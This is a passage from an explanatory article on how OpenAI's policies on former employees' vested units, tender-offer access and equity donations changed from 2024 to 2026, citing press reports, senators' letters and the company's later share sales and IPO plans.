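OpenAI promised in May 2024 not to cancel anyone's vested units, and in June it promised former employees nearly the same terms as current staff in future tender offers. It has run three large share sales since then, all open to former employees, and published accounts are consistent with these promises. But OpenAI made the June promise in a policy notice that it could change, and it does not appear to have given up its power to decide who can sell.

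### The memo of 23 May 2024

Five days after Altman's post, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also freed them from their promises not to disparage the company and from any non-solicitation clause, which usually stops people from recruiting their old colleagues. The standard paperwork for employees who left in the future would not include a non-disparagement clause.

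OpenAI did not release former employees whose non-disparagement clauses were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg therefore wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Those with mutual clauses had probably negotiated their exits individually, so they may have included senior staff with a lot to disclose.

The memo meant that OpenAI would not cancel the former employee's 3,000 vested units if she had refused to sign. If she had signed, it would not try to recover them because she had criticised the company. But the memo did not help her sell them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows AI, pointed out at the time that OpenAI had said nothing about access to tender offers or about its option to buy units back at fair market value. It also had not mentioned the former employees who had left to found its rival Anthropic.

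### The June policy

OpenAI addressed most of Branwen's list within a month. In the week before 24 June, it posted a document in the software its equity holders use, and CNBC obtained a copy. OpenAI wrote that "all sellers" could sell up to the same amount, whether they still worked for the company or had left. The rule covered advisers as well as employees. People who had gone to competitors could take part in the same tender offers as other former staff. The company also promised not to enforce any clause that forced a holder to sell at fair market value, and to revise its documents accordingly.

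The change for former employees at competitors is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier claim that it excluded them to protect sensitive information. Either OpenAI had found a way to disclose less, or secrecy had mattered less than OpenAI claimed.

Current staff would still have priority if holders wanted to sell more than the buyers had agreed to buy. OpenAI would fill current employees' orders first, and former employees might face a "cutback". A company that uses equity to retain staff has an obvious reason for this, since current employees who cannot sell may leave. The rule was milder than the old one, which had set a lower cap on former employees' sales even when buyers wanted enough shares to fill every order. CNBC noted that OpenAI did not say in the document whether donation rounds would stay closed to former employees.

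The equal limit applied to "all sellers", but section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement left a larger gap by letting the manager decide who could sell. OpenAI gave up one reason for excluding people when it admitted those working at competitors, but CNBC reported no similar promise about people who had criticised the company or refused to sign something.

A former employee who had relied on the notice might persuade an arbitrator to hold OpenAI to its promise, but her case would be much easier to make if the same words were in the Aestas agreement.

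### Did OpenAI change the contracts?

In July 2024, the five senators wrote to Altman about, among other things, OpenAI's power to exclude people from tender offers. If OpenAI meant to keep that power, they asked it to explain why and to describe any safeguards against using it to deter whistleblowers. Kwon's reply of 31 July did neither. He wrote that OpenAI had contacted current and former employees again in July and had updated its "relevant documents", but he was referring to cancellation and non-disparagement.

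Other members of Congress asked to see the new wording in response to whistleblowers, who had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law. The whistleblowers wanted the regulator to act even if the company was already reforming the agreements. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator whose staff had twice asked OpenAI for records in July, requested the updated agreements by 15 August. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democrats, asked for the May and July messages and the revised documents by 22 August. They also asked whether the employee handbook, which prohibits retaliation, or an employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted. The same question applies to the June policy and the Aestas agreement.

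OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rewrote the redemption clause, as it had promised, or changed section 7.9 at all.

OpenAI's newer *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, mostly leaves this gap open. It prohibits "any adverse action" against people who raise concerns in good faith. Its examples are of dismissal, demotion, harassment and the like, but the wording is broad enough to cover barring a current employee from a share sale because she had reported a safety problem. However, the policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to OpenAI. It includes former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires it. The policy also protects reports made inside the company or to public authorities, but not criticism in the press, except in limited circumstances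 under EU law. A former employee in San Francisco who was excluded from a tender offer after writing a critical article could not rely on it.

### Three more sales

| Sale | Buyer | Size | Valuation | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SoftBank | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | $10 million |
| October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $30 million |
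| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Unclear |

SoftBank's purchase was the first test of the June policy, and its terms for former staff are the best documented. Current and former employees had the same deadline, 24 December, so former staff no longer had to wait months for their turn. The two-year holding rule applied to both groups, according to CNBC. It shut out most of OpenAI's workforce, which then numbered more than 2,000, but anyone who had left before December 2022 would have met it.

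Current and former employees had the same limit only if SoftBank wanted to buy everything on offer. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI's rules let every eligible current employee sell up to $10 million regardless of demand, but guaranteed former employees only $2 million. In the worst case, the limits would have been the same as in at least two of the rounds before the reform.

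The worst case was possible, because eligible holders had $2 billion of stock to sell and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion. Suppose every holder had offered all their stock, and $800 million of it belonged to former employees. With an equal cut, each person would have sold 80 per cent of their stock. Under OpenAI's rule, current employees would have sold all of their $1.2 billion, and former employees would have sold $400 million, half of what they had offered. Some holders probably kept their stock, which would have made any cut smaller. It is not clear whether OpenAI had to make one.

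The sale also tested OpenAI's promise to former employees at competitors. Goldman observed that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left in 2021 to found Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria. Anthropic would not comment on whether any of its employees were taking part. If the three did qualify, they could each collect millions of dollars in the sale while leading a close rival. A year earlier, they would have had to sell separately.

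The next sale was several times larger. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported in August that current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares. OpenAI then raised the limit to $10.3 billion, but holders sold only $6.6 billion, according to a CNBC story reposted by Newsio (2025). Particle.news' summary, *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*, reported that the two-year rule again applied to both current and former staff.

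Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold shares, and that OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million a person. About 75 of them sold the maximum, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, citing The Wall Street Journal. They would have received about $2.25 billion, a third of the $6.6 billion total. The accounts do not divide the sellers into current and former staff, but they mention only one limit. If the buyers were ready to take the full $10.3 billion, OpenAI did not need to cut anyone's order, and the priority for current staff had no effect.

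These two sales largely solved the problem for the former employee with $12 million of units, who would have needed six rounds to sell them all under the old limit. At worst, she could have sold $2 million to SoftBank at $210 a unit. By October 2025 the price was about $430, so her remaining $10 million would have grown to about $20.5 million, and the new limit would have let her sell all of it at once. If a cutback had reduced her sale in 2024, she would have ended up with more money, though she could not have known that at the time.

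In August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg, reported that current and former employees had sold about $7 billion of shares at roughly the valuation of the latest funding round. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) added that preparations for the deal had begun in March, after OpenAI raised a record $122 billion.

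When OpenAI buys the shares itself, it decides how much to spend as well as who may sell, so a shortage of outside buyers is no longer a reason to cut back former employees' sales. OpenAI also benefits from a low price, though in this case it paid about what investors had recently paid. It is unclear whether former employees had the same limit as current ones, or whether current employees again had priority.

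There appear to be no reports that OpenAI excluded a critic from any of the three sales, although most former employees were by then free to complain. This is some evidence of restraint, and it would be stronger if one of the company's open critics had said publicly that they sold shares.

The timing has also improved. Since December 2024, OpenAI has completed a tender offer roughly every ten months, slightly more often than the yearly pace it had aimed for.

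### Donations

Former employees waited longer for permission to donate their equity. OpenAI held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022. After the SoftBank sale, it told employees to expect another round soon, then put it on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025). Employees complained in Slack threads and at all-hands meetings. In November 2025, the company's equity team told current and former employees by email that both groups could donate eligible shares.

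This went further than the June 2024 policy, which left the question open. But a source told Field that OpenAI was about 18 months late, and that it had used the chance to donate as a selling point when recruiting. OpenAI also gave people much less time to decide than the 20 business days of a tender offer, while strongly recommending that they consult a tax or financial adviser. Some had fewer units left to give because they hadn't known a donation round was coming.

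The order of events probably cost charities money. In the United States, a donor who gives away appreciated shares can usually deduct their full value, within limits, and pays no tax on the gain. If she sells first, she owes tax on the gain and has less to give. An employee who sold in October because she did not expect to be able to donate could not undo the sale in November. Still, many holders moved some of their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charity-run accounts that let the donor recommend grants over time.

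The round also came too late for Beth Barnes of METR, who had wanted to donate her units but had already sold them.

### The restructuring and a public listing

OpenAI completed its conversion to a more conventional for-profit company in late October 2025, after more than a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The conversion's effect on price is clearer than its effect on holders' rights. Sellers in that month's tender offer received about $430 a unit, and by mid-November a unit was worth about $483. Field's source thought part of the rise came from OpenAI owing its nonprofit less of any future profits, which left more for everyone else. Someone who sold $30 million of units in October missed a gain of about $3.7 million.

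OpenAI does not appear to have published the terms on which employees' units carried over into the new structure. Reporters' current use of "shares" and "stock" doesn't clarify those terms, because they were already using the same words in 2024. Holders may still need the company's consent to sell. Company-run tender offers remain the main way for employees of private companies to turn equity into cash before a listing, as 金融界 noted, although some employees sell through separate private deals.

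A public listing would end that dependence. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed the registration statement required for a listing, saying it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Three months later Altman ruled out a listing that year because he thought it an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety, Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

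EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by 1 December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, at a lower valuation than it had sought in September, because investors had shown less interest than it expected.

Even after a listing, former employees would not be able to sell at once. Companies and their banks usually bar existing holders from selling during a lock-up period, often 180 days. If OpenAI listed at the end of June 2027 on those terms, former employees could not sell on the open market until late December.
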